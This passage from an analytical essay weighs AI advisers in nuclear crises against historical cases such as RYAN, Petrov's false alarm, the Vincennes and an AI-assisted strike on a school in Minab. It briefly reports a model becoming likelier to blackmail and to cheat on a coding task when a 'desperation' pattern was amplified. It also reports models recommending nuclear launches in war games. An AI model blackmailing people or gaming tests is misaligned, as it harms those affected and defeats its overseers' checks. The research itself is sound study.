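Payne compared each model's prediction of its opponent's next action with what the opponent did. Claude's predictions were within 50 points on the hidden scale 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. That margin is wide, since a diplomatic protest and a border incursion are less than 50 points apart. The opponents were also language models, which may be easier for another model to predict than a human leader.

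Researchers can also test whether advice changes when it should. They could give a model the leader's four warning signs, ask whether to order an alert, and then add a report that the rival holds the same exercise every autumn. A good adviser should then be less inclined to recommend the alert, but its advice should not depend on the order of the reports. The simulated teams of pacifists and sociopaths failed a test like this because a change that should have mattered had no significant effect.

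A model's recommendation also depends on the options it is given. The nuclear benchmark's standard questions had no option to ask for more information, consult allies or send the rival a private message. A model answering them could not have recommended finding out about the exercise, though that may be the best thing the leader can do tonight. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a small sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time.

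### How far the results apply to newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests, but some tendencies may persist from one generation to the next. Payne noticed that his three models behaved much like earlier models from the same companies in a simpler game about cooperation, in which Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models were cooperative and Claude was flexible.

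Other comparisons are less reassuring. Payne calls Claude Sonnet 4 a "calculating hawk", while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was among the least forceful models on the benchmark's escalation questions. Both the model and the test were different, so it is impossible to say which accounts for the change. The same model can also behave differently from one subject to another. Sonnet 4.5 was restrained about escalation but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than most of the other models.

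Jensen and colleagues say that their findings apply only to the versions they tested, and that a government's own system, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the model it is built on. The leader's government would therefore need to test the exact system it plans to use, and test it again after every update. League and Dawson suggest keeping a copy of the model on local computers so that the developer can't change it partway through a study. But the best models may not be available to run locally, and those may be the ones that leaders consult in a crisis.

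## Emotion, stress and framing in people and in models

The third claim in the case for the machine is that it would advise the leader without emotion. This could mean that the machine feels no fear or anger, that irrelevant wording doesn't change its answers, or that it gives proper weight to the people who would die. A machine can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a pocket calculator feels no fear, but it doesn't account for deaths unless someone enters them.

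The claim also assumes that leaders would decide better without their emotions. Studies of real crises support this only in part.

### Leaders under stress

Much of the evidence comes from the weeks before the First World War. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) analysed messages between top policymakers and found that, as stress increased, leaders thought more about time pressure and the immediate future. They also came to believe that they had no choice themselves, while their enemies were still free to stop. Both the leader in the scenario and the rival could easily feel the same way tonight.

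Leaders also had distorted information. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, studied British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents from 1914. When reporting statements, writers exaggerated the other side's language about power and toned down their own side's. A program given such reports receives information distorted by the writers' fear, even if it has no fear of its own.

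It is less clear that stress caused the war. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that the leaders of 1914 never lost control of events. In his account, the German chancellor gave up on peace after weeks of stressful negotiation and chose to let events take their course. Leaders may also have felt they had few options because they did have fewer by the end of July.

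### Measuring how leaders think

Psychologists have tried to measure such changes with a score called integrative complexity, which runs from 1 to 7 (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003, *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance*). The score combines differentiation, which means recognising more than one legitimate view of a question, and integration, which means seeing how those views are connected. The examples below are invented to fit the scenario.

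| Score | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One view | "They have moved troops to the border, so they are going to attack." |
| 3 | Several views, with no connection between them | "They may be planning an attack. They may also be holding an exercise." |
| 5 | A connection, such as a trade-off | "An alert would protect us from an attack, but it could provoke one if this is only an exercise." |
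| 7 | A general principle that explains the connections | "Whatever protects us can look like a threat to them, so we should choose steps that protect us a lot and threaten them little." |

Trained scorers usually rate at least five randomly chosen paragraphs for each leader and period, then average the scores. They judge how the writer reasons, regardless of whether the writer is right.

*Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (Suedfeld and Tetlock, 1977) scored the complexity of leaders' messages from five crises. Two of the crises led to war (1914 and Korea in 1950), and three ended peacefully (Agadir in 1911, Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962). Complexity was significantly lower in the crises that ended in war. As each crisis approached its climax, complexity fell in the two that led to war and rose or stayed the same in the other three.

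Five crises is a small sample. If complexity were unrelated to war and fell in two of the five at random, there would be a one in ten chance that those two were the ones that ended in war. But other studies found similar patterns. *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977) found that speeches at the United Nations, except those by Soviet representatives, became less complex in the months before four Middle East wars. Before surprise attacks, complexity fell in the attacker's statements but not in the victim's.

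The last finding suggests that a program could score the rival's speeches tonight as an extra indicator. A rival planning a surprise attack has good reason to sound thoughtful, but past attackers apparently didn't manage it. A rival that knew a computer was scoring its speeches might do better.

There are several reasons for caution about what the scores mean:

- Leaders may speak simply in order to look firm. Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that American leaders' private remarks were significantly more complex than their public ones. Studies of other leaders have often found no such difference.
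- Someone else may have written the speech.
- A leader who has already decided on war has less need to discuss alternatives, so the decision may cause the fall in complexity rather than the other way round.
- According to *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians*, the measure's developer and his students carried out most of the early studies.

Later work with a computer-scored version gave mixed results. *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (Morrison, 2024) used texts by American, British and Russian or Soviet leaders from the nineteenth century onwards. It found that lower complexity was associated with greater reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, but had no statistically significant link with starting the violence. An earlier presentation, *The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (Morrison,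 2023), reported that complexity was higher when a crisis threatened a country's existence or could do it grave damage, so a serious threat doesn't always make leaders think more simply.

Having options may matter more than staying calm. During the Cuban missile crisis, the thinking of President Kennedy's inner circle became more complex at first, then less complex as options ran out. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, John and Robert Kennedy didn't show this decline. They were the only members of the group who knew of a secret agreement to later remove American missiles from Turkey. A machine might therefore help a stressed leader most by suggesting an option nobody has considered, as GPT-4 did in the Taiwan game.

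Complex thinking can also lead to bad decisions. Neville Chamberlain's policy towards Nazi Germany was more complex than Winston Churchill's because Chamberlain tried to balance deterrence with reassurance, but Suedfeld and colleagues point out that Hitler outmanoeuvred him.

### Patients who reasoned well and decided badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made the best-known argument that people need emotion to make good decisions. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They did well on tests of intelligence and reasoning but felt little emotion, and many made disastrous choices. A patient he called Elliot lost his job, his savings and his marriage after surgery to remove a brain tumour.

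Another patient drove safely over an icy road where a different driver had panicked and skidded. Soon afterwards, he spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment. His lack of fear helped him follow a clear rule, such as not braking on ice, but left him stuck when no rule settled the question.

Damasio proposed that people learn to attach feelings to situations, and that these feelings steer them away from bad options before they have compared all the options. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this in 1997 with four decks of cards. Two decks gave large rewards but larger penalties, so players who kept choosing them lost money. Healthy players began to sweat before choosing from the bad decks, and switched to the good ones before they could explain why. The patients didn't sweat in advance and kept choosing from the bad decks.

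Critics have offered other explanations. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of wins. Patients with this kind of brain damage then did as well as healthy people, which suggests that they had trouble letting go of a first impression.

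Emotion can also make people too cautious. Baba Shiv, Damasio and colleagues offered players 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss that paid $2.50 if they won and nothing if they lost. Each $1 bet returned $1.25 on average, so betting every time was the best policy. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet 84% of the time, while healthy players bet 58% of the time, and the patients ended with more money.

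This doesn't show that a machine needs feelings. A program can pick an appointment at random, and it can compare raising an alert with waiting once someone enters values for how bad each outcome would be. But feelings can help people choose those values. The case for emotion is therefore a reason to choose them carefully rather than to reject the machine.

### Fear, anger and the nuclear brink

Schelling compared nuclear rivals to two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where both might slip. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott object that this leaves out human choice. If a warship fires by accident, a leader still has to decide how to respond, and that decision may depend on how well they control fear, anger or a desire for revenge.

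Pauly and McDermott cite research showing that anger makes people take more risks and feel more confident of victory, while fear makes them more pessimistic and cautious. A machine that removed a leader's anger might therefore prevent a war, but removing the leader's fear might make war more likely.

Fear can restrain people, but it can also encourage a first strike, as in Schelling's example of the burglar. With the earlier values for a first strike (F = 100 for striking on a false alarm and B = 4 for striking before a real attack), the chance of attack would have to exceed 96% to justify striking. Fear of nuclear war raises F and therefore the threshold, but a leader who was terrified of being hit first might raise B to 400. The threshold would then fall to 100 ÷ 500, or 20%, and the program's 29% would seem to justify starting a war.

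Pauly and McDermott conclude that emotion makes crises even more unstable than Schelling's theory suggests. The political scientist Joshua Rovner is less pessimistic. In the roundtable by Hymans and colleagues, he suggests that a special fear of nuclear weapons has stopped leaders from using them. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reportedly went pale when he saw estimates of what a nuclear war in Europe would do.

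Rovner's evidence fits other explanations too. Leaders may have held back because they calculated that the enemy would retaliate, a calculation a machine could also make. They may also have been lucky. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through 75 years without one would have been about 47%.

Another critic in the roundtable, Marika Landau-Wells, thinks Pauly and McDermott rely too much on Schelling's climbers. Real climbers who share a rope aren't usually enemies, so the comparison is little help in understanding how a crisis begins or ends. She adds that a threat works only if the other side can imagine a reason for carrying it out. A rival that knew a machine was advising the leader might therefore worry less about an angry response and more about a technical fault.

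### Emotion without feeling

A language model can reproduce patterns it learned from text by people who were frightened, angry or desperate, although no experiment has shown that a model feels fear.

Emotional wording can change how a model describes itself. In 2025, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire designed for people. Its average score rose from about 31 to 68 after it was given accounts of traumatic events, including military combat, then fell to about 44 after it was given relaxation exercises. A change in questionnaire scores doesn't show that the model felt anxious or would give a leader worse advice.

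In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to emotions such as desperation and calm. When they strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on a programming task. The researchers didn't claim that the model felt anything, but for the leader, the effect on behaviour matters more than whether the model has feelings.

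### Gains, losses and the choice of words

People often take more risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. This is part of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether language models do the same. He gave five models invented scenarios, each with three options that had the same expected value:

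- a certain gain of half a point
- a 50% chance of one point
- a 25% chance of two points

Each scenario had two versions, one in which the points were gains and one in which they were losses that the model could prevent. The military options were to negotiate, match the other side's move or escalate.

| Scenario | Matched: losses | Matched: gains | Escalated: losses | Escalated: gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
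| Maritime crisis | 75% | 45% | 1% | 0% |
| Border dispute | 75% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Trade route | 12% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Border dispute in French | 69% | 57% | 6% | 3% |

The models took more risk to prevent losses in the two military crises, but not in the trade dispute. They chose the most extreme option, escalation, only once in 720 decisions across the three English scenarios. Payne therefore thinks earlier warnings about models escalating were too simple. But in his nuclear games the following year, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, so this restraint doesn't hold everywhere.

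The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the same problems as pure mathematics. Both rated the options as equally good every time. But OpenAI's o3 still took significantly more risk to prevent losses in the English maritime and border crises, even though it correctly worked out the expected values in about 85% of its military decisions.

Some of this may have been sensible, because the two versions differed in more than wording. In one, the other side had started taking something. When o3 chose to match a move in one of these cases, its stated reason was that giving way would encourage further incursions. The problem is clearest in a sports scenario, where models chose an all-out attack 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% when the score was tied. The losing team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, so preventing another half-point would hardly have helped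 it.

A cleaner test would keep the facts identical and change only the wording. An aide could ask the model about an alert that would save 4,000 of 10,000 soldiers if the rival attacked, then ask again but say that 6,000 of the 10,000 would die. If the advice changed, the cause would be either the wording or the model's ordinary inconsistency.

### The same nuclear decision in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, August 2026) came closer to changing only the words. In the study, nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a game about controlling a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so it could destroy its opponent and win without any risk of retaliation. The instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and didn't mention civilians or morality.

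Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages, with Alpha losing, tied or already winning. The table shows how often four of the models recommended a nuclear launch in English and Japanese.

| Model | Losing: English | Losing: Japanese | Tied: English | Tied: Japanese | Winning: English | Winning: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
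| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Using Japanese instead of English made a large difference to some models and almost none to others. Switching from English to another language didn't always make models more restrained. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended a launch every time in French and Portuguese.

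Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When Alpha was winning and the prompt was in English, the model launched 93% of the time if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in Japanese. Without an instruction about reasoning, it had launched 40% of the time on the English prompt. So telling it to reason in the language it was already using more than doubled the launch rate.

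Translation might explain part of the difference, since Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts and could have changed their tone. But translation can't explain the fall from 93% to 37%, because both versions used the same English prompt apart from the instruction about reasoning.

Irrelevant wording therefore does affect at least some language models. A fixed formula does better, because it receives numbers and gives the same result whatever language its users speak. But if analysts supply those numbers, the wording of the reports may already have influenced the analysts.

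### The weight of human lives

Testing whether a machine gives enough weight to deaths is harder, because people disagree about how much is enough. But the right amount shouldn't depend on the language of the discussion. Claude Sonnet recommended a launch in 93% of its English answers and 17% of its Japanese answers for the same tied game, so at least one of those rates had to be wrong.

Models that mentioned human costs tended to show more restraint. When Claude Sonnet answered in English and Alpha was winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 cases where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Mentioning morality may have changed the decision, or the model may have produced moral reasons to go with a decision it was already likely to make. Touchent says the experiment can't separate these explanations.

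The results don't show that GPT-5.2 would ignore real deaths. The prompt described an academic game, in which no real people die. GPT-5.2 rarely recommended nuclear use in the nuclear benchmark's more realistic crises. But military staff also plan with games, and a model may weigh human life differently in an exercise than in a real crisis.

People are not a reliable standard for weighing deaths. Pauly and McDermott cite research on "psychic numbing", the tendency to become relatively less sensitive to suffering as the number of victims grows. A formula can avoid this by giving each additional death the same weight, so that a million deaths count a thousand times as much as a thousand. Its designers must still decide whether to count the rival's civilians as much as their own.

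Leaving deaths out is worse than giving them a slightly wrong value. In one answer, GPT-5.2 justified a launch partly on the grounds that the game's rules set no penalty for it. If the leader's program had the same omission, the penalty for striking on a false alarm could be zero. The action threshold would then also be zero, and even a 0.1% chance of attack would be enough for the program to recommend a first strike.

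## What happened when military machines gave the warning

The Soviet computer model mentioned earlier was similar to the leader's program. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed it in the 1970s to warn of an American surprise attack. Its name, VRYAN, comes from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and many writers shorten it to RYAN. Soviet leaders received its results during some of the tensest years of the Cold War.

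### A computer that measured Soviet weakness

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a model with about 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic strength. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo, the small committee that ran the country, received monthly reports.

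The model gave the combined power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and put Soviet power on the same scale.

| Soviet power (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's estimate in 1984 |
| 40 | Danger level: below this, the KGB and the military would tell the Politburo that they could not guarantee the country's security |

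The board also reports a claim, whose source is redacted, that the Soviet Union would strike first within weeks of falling below 40. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and the model apparently had no link to military operational plans.

A score of 45 measured American superiority, not the probability of an attack. The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack by surprise if it gained decisive superiority. To infer American intentions from the score, they would have needed to know how often states with such an advantage attack. The most obvious earlier case was evidence against their assumption. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons.

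Because of this assumption, the measured danger could grow even if American leaders' intentions did not change. If Soviet power stayed the same while American power grew by 12.5%, the score would fall from 45 to 40. The designers had also reportedly chosen elements they thought had decided the Second World War, when nuclear weapons were used only at the end and intercontinental missiles did not yet exist.

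The model may well have been right that Soviet forces were weak. No Soviet bombers stood ready for immediate take-off, and only 15–18% of the missile submarines were usually at sea. American analysts ran similar simulations and found that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. The board suspects that the model appealed to Soviet leaders partly because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. But they would still have had to guess at American intentions, even if the model had measured Soviet weakness perfectly.

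### Agents who looked for matching signs

In early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to prepare an estimate of world trends, which concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. That May, according to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, KGB chief Yuri Andropov told his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He ordered the KGB and military intelligence to work together to look for signs of it.

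The computer was one of several possible causes of this alarm. Fischer thinks American naval and air operations close to Soviet territory also contributed. These operations continued for years, and during a Pacific exercise in spring 1983, Navy aircraft simulated a bombing run over a Soviet-held island. NATO was also about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes, though the board notes that the missiles' range was too short to reach Moscow from there.

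Some of the signs that agents had to look for were obvious, such as NATO's war plans and the readiness of its bases. Others were stranger:

- movements of money and gold on Wall Street, and of expensive jewellery and rare paintings
- campaigns for blood donors, and the price of blood
- activity at banks, post offices and slaughterhouses

A government expecting a nuclear war might well stockpile blood and meat. But blood drives are also common in peacetime, so seeing one is almost no evidence of war preparations (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Fischer adds that British donors give blood for free, so the KGB's London office had no price to watch.

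The Soviet Union had tried this kind of indicator before, and it failed to warn of the German invasion in 1941. That year, Soviet military intelligence monitored mutton prices in Nazi-occupied Europe. It reasoned that an army about to invade Russia would need sheepskin coats for the winter, so many sheep would be slaughtered and the price of mutton would fall. Hitler expected to win by the autumn and did not prepare for winter, so the sign never appeared. Stalin also had many direct warnings of the invasion, but he chose reassuring explanations for them. Fischer thinks Stalin's successors learned to assume the worst, which made them less likely to miss an attack but more likely to see one that was not coming.

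In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. Headquarters believed an attack would come 7–10 days after NATO's preliminary decision, so a routine report could have arrived too late. But the schedule guaranteed a steady supply of material.

Most of the officers in London did not believe in the threat, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. The officers sent reports anyway. According to the board, one top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise came from a British newspaper, and another urgent message from a BBC report. Headquarters singled out London's report of a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting.

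The reports usually lacked context or specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not tell how weak they were. Suppose officers notice 100 events, 95 of them plainly harmless and five that could look like preparations for war. If they report only the five, everything headquarters receives will look alarming. The board describes a cycle in which the leaders' fear produced more reports, which increased their fear. The officers' doubts might have broken the cycle, but the database recorded events such as the blood drive without those doubts.

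### Whether the fear nearly started a war

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise to practice releasing nuclear weapons. That year, the exercise used new procedures and simulated raising forces from normal readiness to a general alert. Soviet war planners assumed that NATO might use an exercise as cover for an attack, as the rival in the scenario could.

The Soviet Union and its allies responded with more than 36 intelligence flights, far more than in earlier years. Some air units suspended ordinary flying, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board believed that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried, and that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger". But it acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war, and that it was hard to judge how deep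 that worry went.

Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw the Soviet activity and advised against raising American readiness in response. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says he may have prevented an accidental war. The board thought the officers in charge had done the right thing by instinct, since nobody had told them Soviet leaders might be afraid.

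Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disputes that there was any near miss. He draws on archives in the Soviet Union's former allies, and he makes several arguments:

- RYAN was "little more than a fledgling research and development project" in 1983, so it could not have sounded an alarm.
- Nearly all the evidence for a near miss goes back to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. The documents he smuggled out show that RYAN existed but do not connect it with Able Archer.
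- Soviet officials' memoirs discuss other dangerous moments of 1983 but not this exercise.
- In July 1981 Andropov told East Germany's security chief that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war".

The last point is striking because Andropov had warned his own officers of a surprise attack only two months earlier. He may have exaggerated to make them work harder, or he may have been unsure. Fischer, whose position is between the two sides, thinks the fear was real but doubts that Able Archer was as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, partly because senior Soviet officials later said they had never heard of the exercise.

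There is fairly good evidence that some Soviet leaders feared an attack. The evidence that they came close to launching one is much weaker, though most of the KGB's archives remain closed. Nobody has established how much the computer contributed. Even the board, which takes the war scare seriously, says it is not clear how far the model drove the Politburo's thinking. RYAN shows how an organisation can build a model on an untested assumption and then reward people for finding evidence that fits, but it does not prove that a warning computer nearly caused a nuclear war.

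The fear had faded by early 1985. According to the board, Soviet leaders had expected an attack for more than two years and it had not come, while the huge search for evidence had apparently found nothing solid. One of the most suspicious men had also been dismissed, and another had died. That January, an officer from London tried to discuss the search with a senior colleague in Moscow, who replied with a swear word. So the lack of evidence did eventually help ease the fear, but it took far longer than the eight hours the leader has.

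### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Machines that give tactical warning work without a theory about an enemy's intentions, but one fault can make a false attack appear on the screen within seconds. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one launched from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner.

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | What people checked |
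|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | Test data in the live warning computers | Satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles |
| June 3, 1980 | Two missiles from submarines, then other numbers that kept changing | A faulty computer chip | The sensors, and screens at another command centre, which showed no attack |
| September 26, 1983 | One American missile, then four more | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Satellite images, which showed no missile, and later ground radar |

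The first two alarms happened in the United States. In November 1979 the screens at several command posts showed the same attack, but this was not independent confirmation because they all received their data from the same computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Officers checked the sensors and established within minutes that the attack was not real. By then fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. The General Accounting Office, the auditor for the US Congress, reviewed the incident in 1981, and NORAD set up a separate site for testing.

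The fault in June 1980 was even smaller. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A chip that cost less than a dollar failed, and 2s replaced some of the zeros. Bomber crews started their engines while officers compared their information. The numbers kept changing in a way that didn't fit an attack, and NORAD's own screens showed no missiles. Three days later the same fault caused a second alarm.

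Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated these alarms for the Senate in 1980 and found that over 18 months NORAD had held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual readings and another 147 to evaluate possible threats. Real attacks are so rare that even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and the staff had a lot of practice at dismissing them.

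The Soviet alarm of September 1983 was harder to dismiss. Relations with the United States were at their worst in years, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that the authorities took for a spy plane. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the centre that received data from the early-warning satellites. The system reported five missile launches, one after another, and rated the warning highly reliable.

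In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the screen. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, and it made little sense to start a nuclear war with five. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. The staff who watched the satellite images could not see a missile. The Conversation says Petrov did not inform his superiors, but by his own account he telephoned them and reported a false alarm. He also said he had not been certain he was right until the time of impact passed.

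Petrov's first reason can be explained with likelihood ratios. Suppose one American attack in 100 would begin with only five missiles, while one false alarm in ten would show about that many. Seeing five missiles would then cut the odds of a real attack to a tenth of what they were. Unlike the alarm, Petrov took this into account. His reasoning could still have been wrong, because Soviet planners worried about a small first strike to kill the leadership before it could respond.

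A system that launched missiles whenever the warning computer showed an attack could have started a war on any of these days. One that also required a signal from separate radars would probably have waited, as the people did. Each time, people recognized the false alarm because they had access to evidence that did not come through the faulty part of the system, and somebody thought to look at it.

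### The Vincennes and the Patriots

People can also make a fatal mistake when the machine is right. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But the crew identified it as an F-14 fighter and then told the captain it was descending towards the ship. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

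Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major role. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, others interpreted what they saw to fit that identification. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

This is some of the best evidence for the claim that a machine without fear would do better, but the machine's design also contributed. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so somebody had to read successive numbers from a small screen and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. That is much harder in a gunfight than at a desk, and a correct number helps a leader only if it is easy to read correctly under pressure.

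In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot air defence systems mistook two friendly aircraft for threats, and the crews trusted the systems' warnings. They shot down a British Tornado on March 23 and an American F/A-18 on April 2, killing three people.

The British inquiry into the first case found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radar. Several things had gone wrong at once:

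- The rules for recognising such missiles were too broad.
- The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working.
- The battery did not have its full communications equipment, so it had less information from other units.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

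The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the system as largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in this war the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Trust in the system worked well against those nine, which were all engaged successfully. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

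Telling crews to trust machines more would have helped on the Vincennes but made the Patriot problem worse, and telling them to trust machines less would have had the opposite effects. In both cases, a check against a separate source could have prevented the deaths, as it did in the nuclear alarms. The leader has far more time than either crew had, and can ask people who have not seen the 29% to read the original reports.

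### AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran

US Central Command, or Centcom, used AI on a much larger scale in the war that began on February 28, 2026. Its main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and that American forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

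Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, has said that AI helps staff get through vast amounts of information quickly, while people make the final decisions about what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* quotes him and adds that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose on its own to attack a school.

The strike happened on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what follows comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

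The error began long before the war. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but by 2017 satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances divided the two. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times over the years, but nobody updated the database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late.

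Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven with its old military label, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists had once taken hours but now took several minutes. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

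Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and none of these units reviewed the site. A review was not required and might not have caught the mistake.

| Question | What was known by late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did the campaign use AI for targeting? | Yes |
| Was the information about the site out of date? | Yes, according to officials and satellite images |
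| Did Maven recommend the site? | Yes, according to officials involved in the investigation |
| Did AI make the strike more likely than it would otherwise have been? | Not established |
| Did a person check the target and approve it? | Retired General David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but no record is public |

The last answer comes from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which reports Petraeus's opinion rather than findings.

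Some former officials blame only the people who built and maintained the target lists, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. This is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but it does not excuse how Centcom used AI in February, when the tools sped up the use of the list and apparently did not catch the error in it.

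Since then, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature has already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Centcom has tightened its procedures and expanded such checks. Without figures on how many errors the feature misses, we cannot tell how much safer the process has become.

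The only longer record comes from early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced there, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise does not show that AI was the cause, because other parts of the campaign may have changed at the same time.

The leader's program estimates the chance of an attack rather than choosing a target, but it could fail in the same way as the targeting process. A note about the rival's annual exercise may be in a database that the program cannot read. The program would then estimate a 29% chance of attack with no sign that anything was missing, and the advisers might assume that it had checked for such a note.

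### What the records leave out

These cases are a biased sample of how warning machines perform. People investigate disasters because someone has died, and they remember near misses because the story is frightening. Few people write about the nights when nervous officers checked a radar screen and were reassured to see it empty. There may have been many such nights during the war scare of the 1980s, and the machines may have reassured officers more often than they alarmed them.

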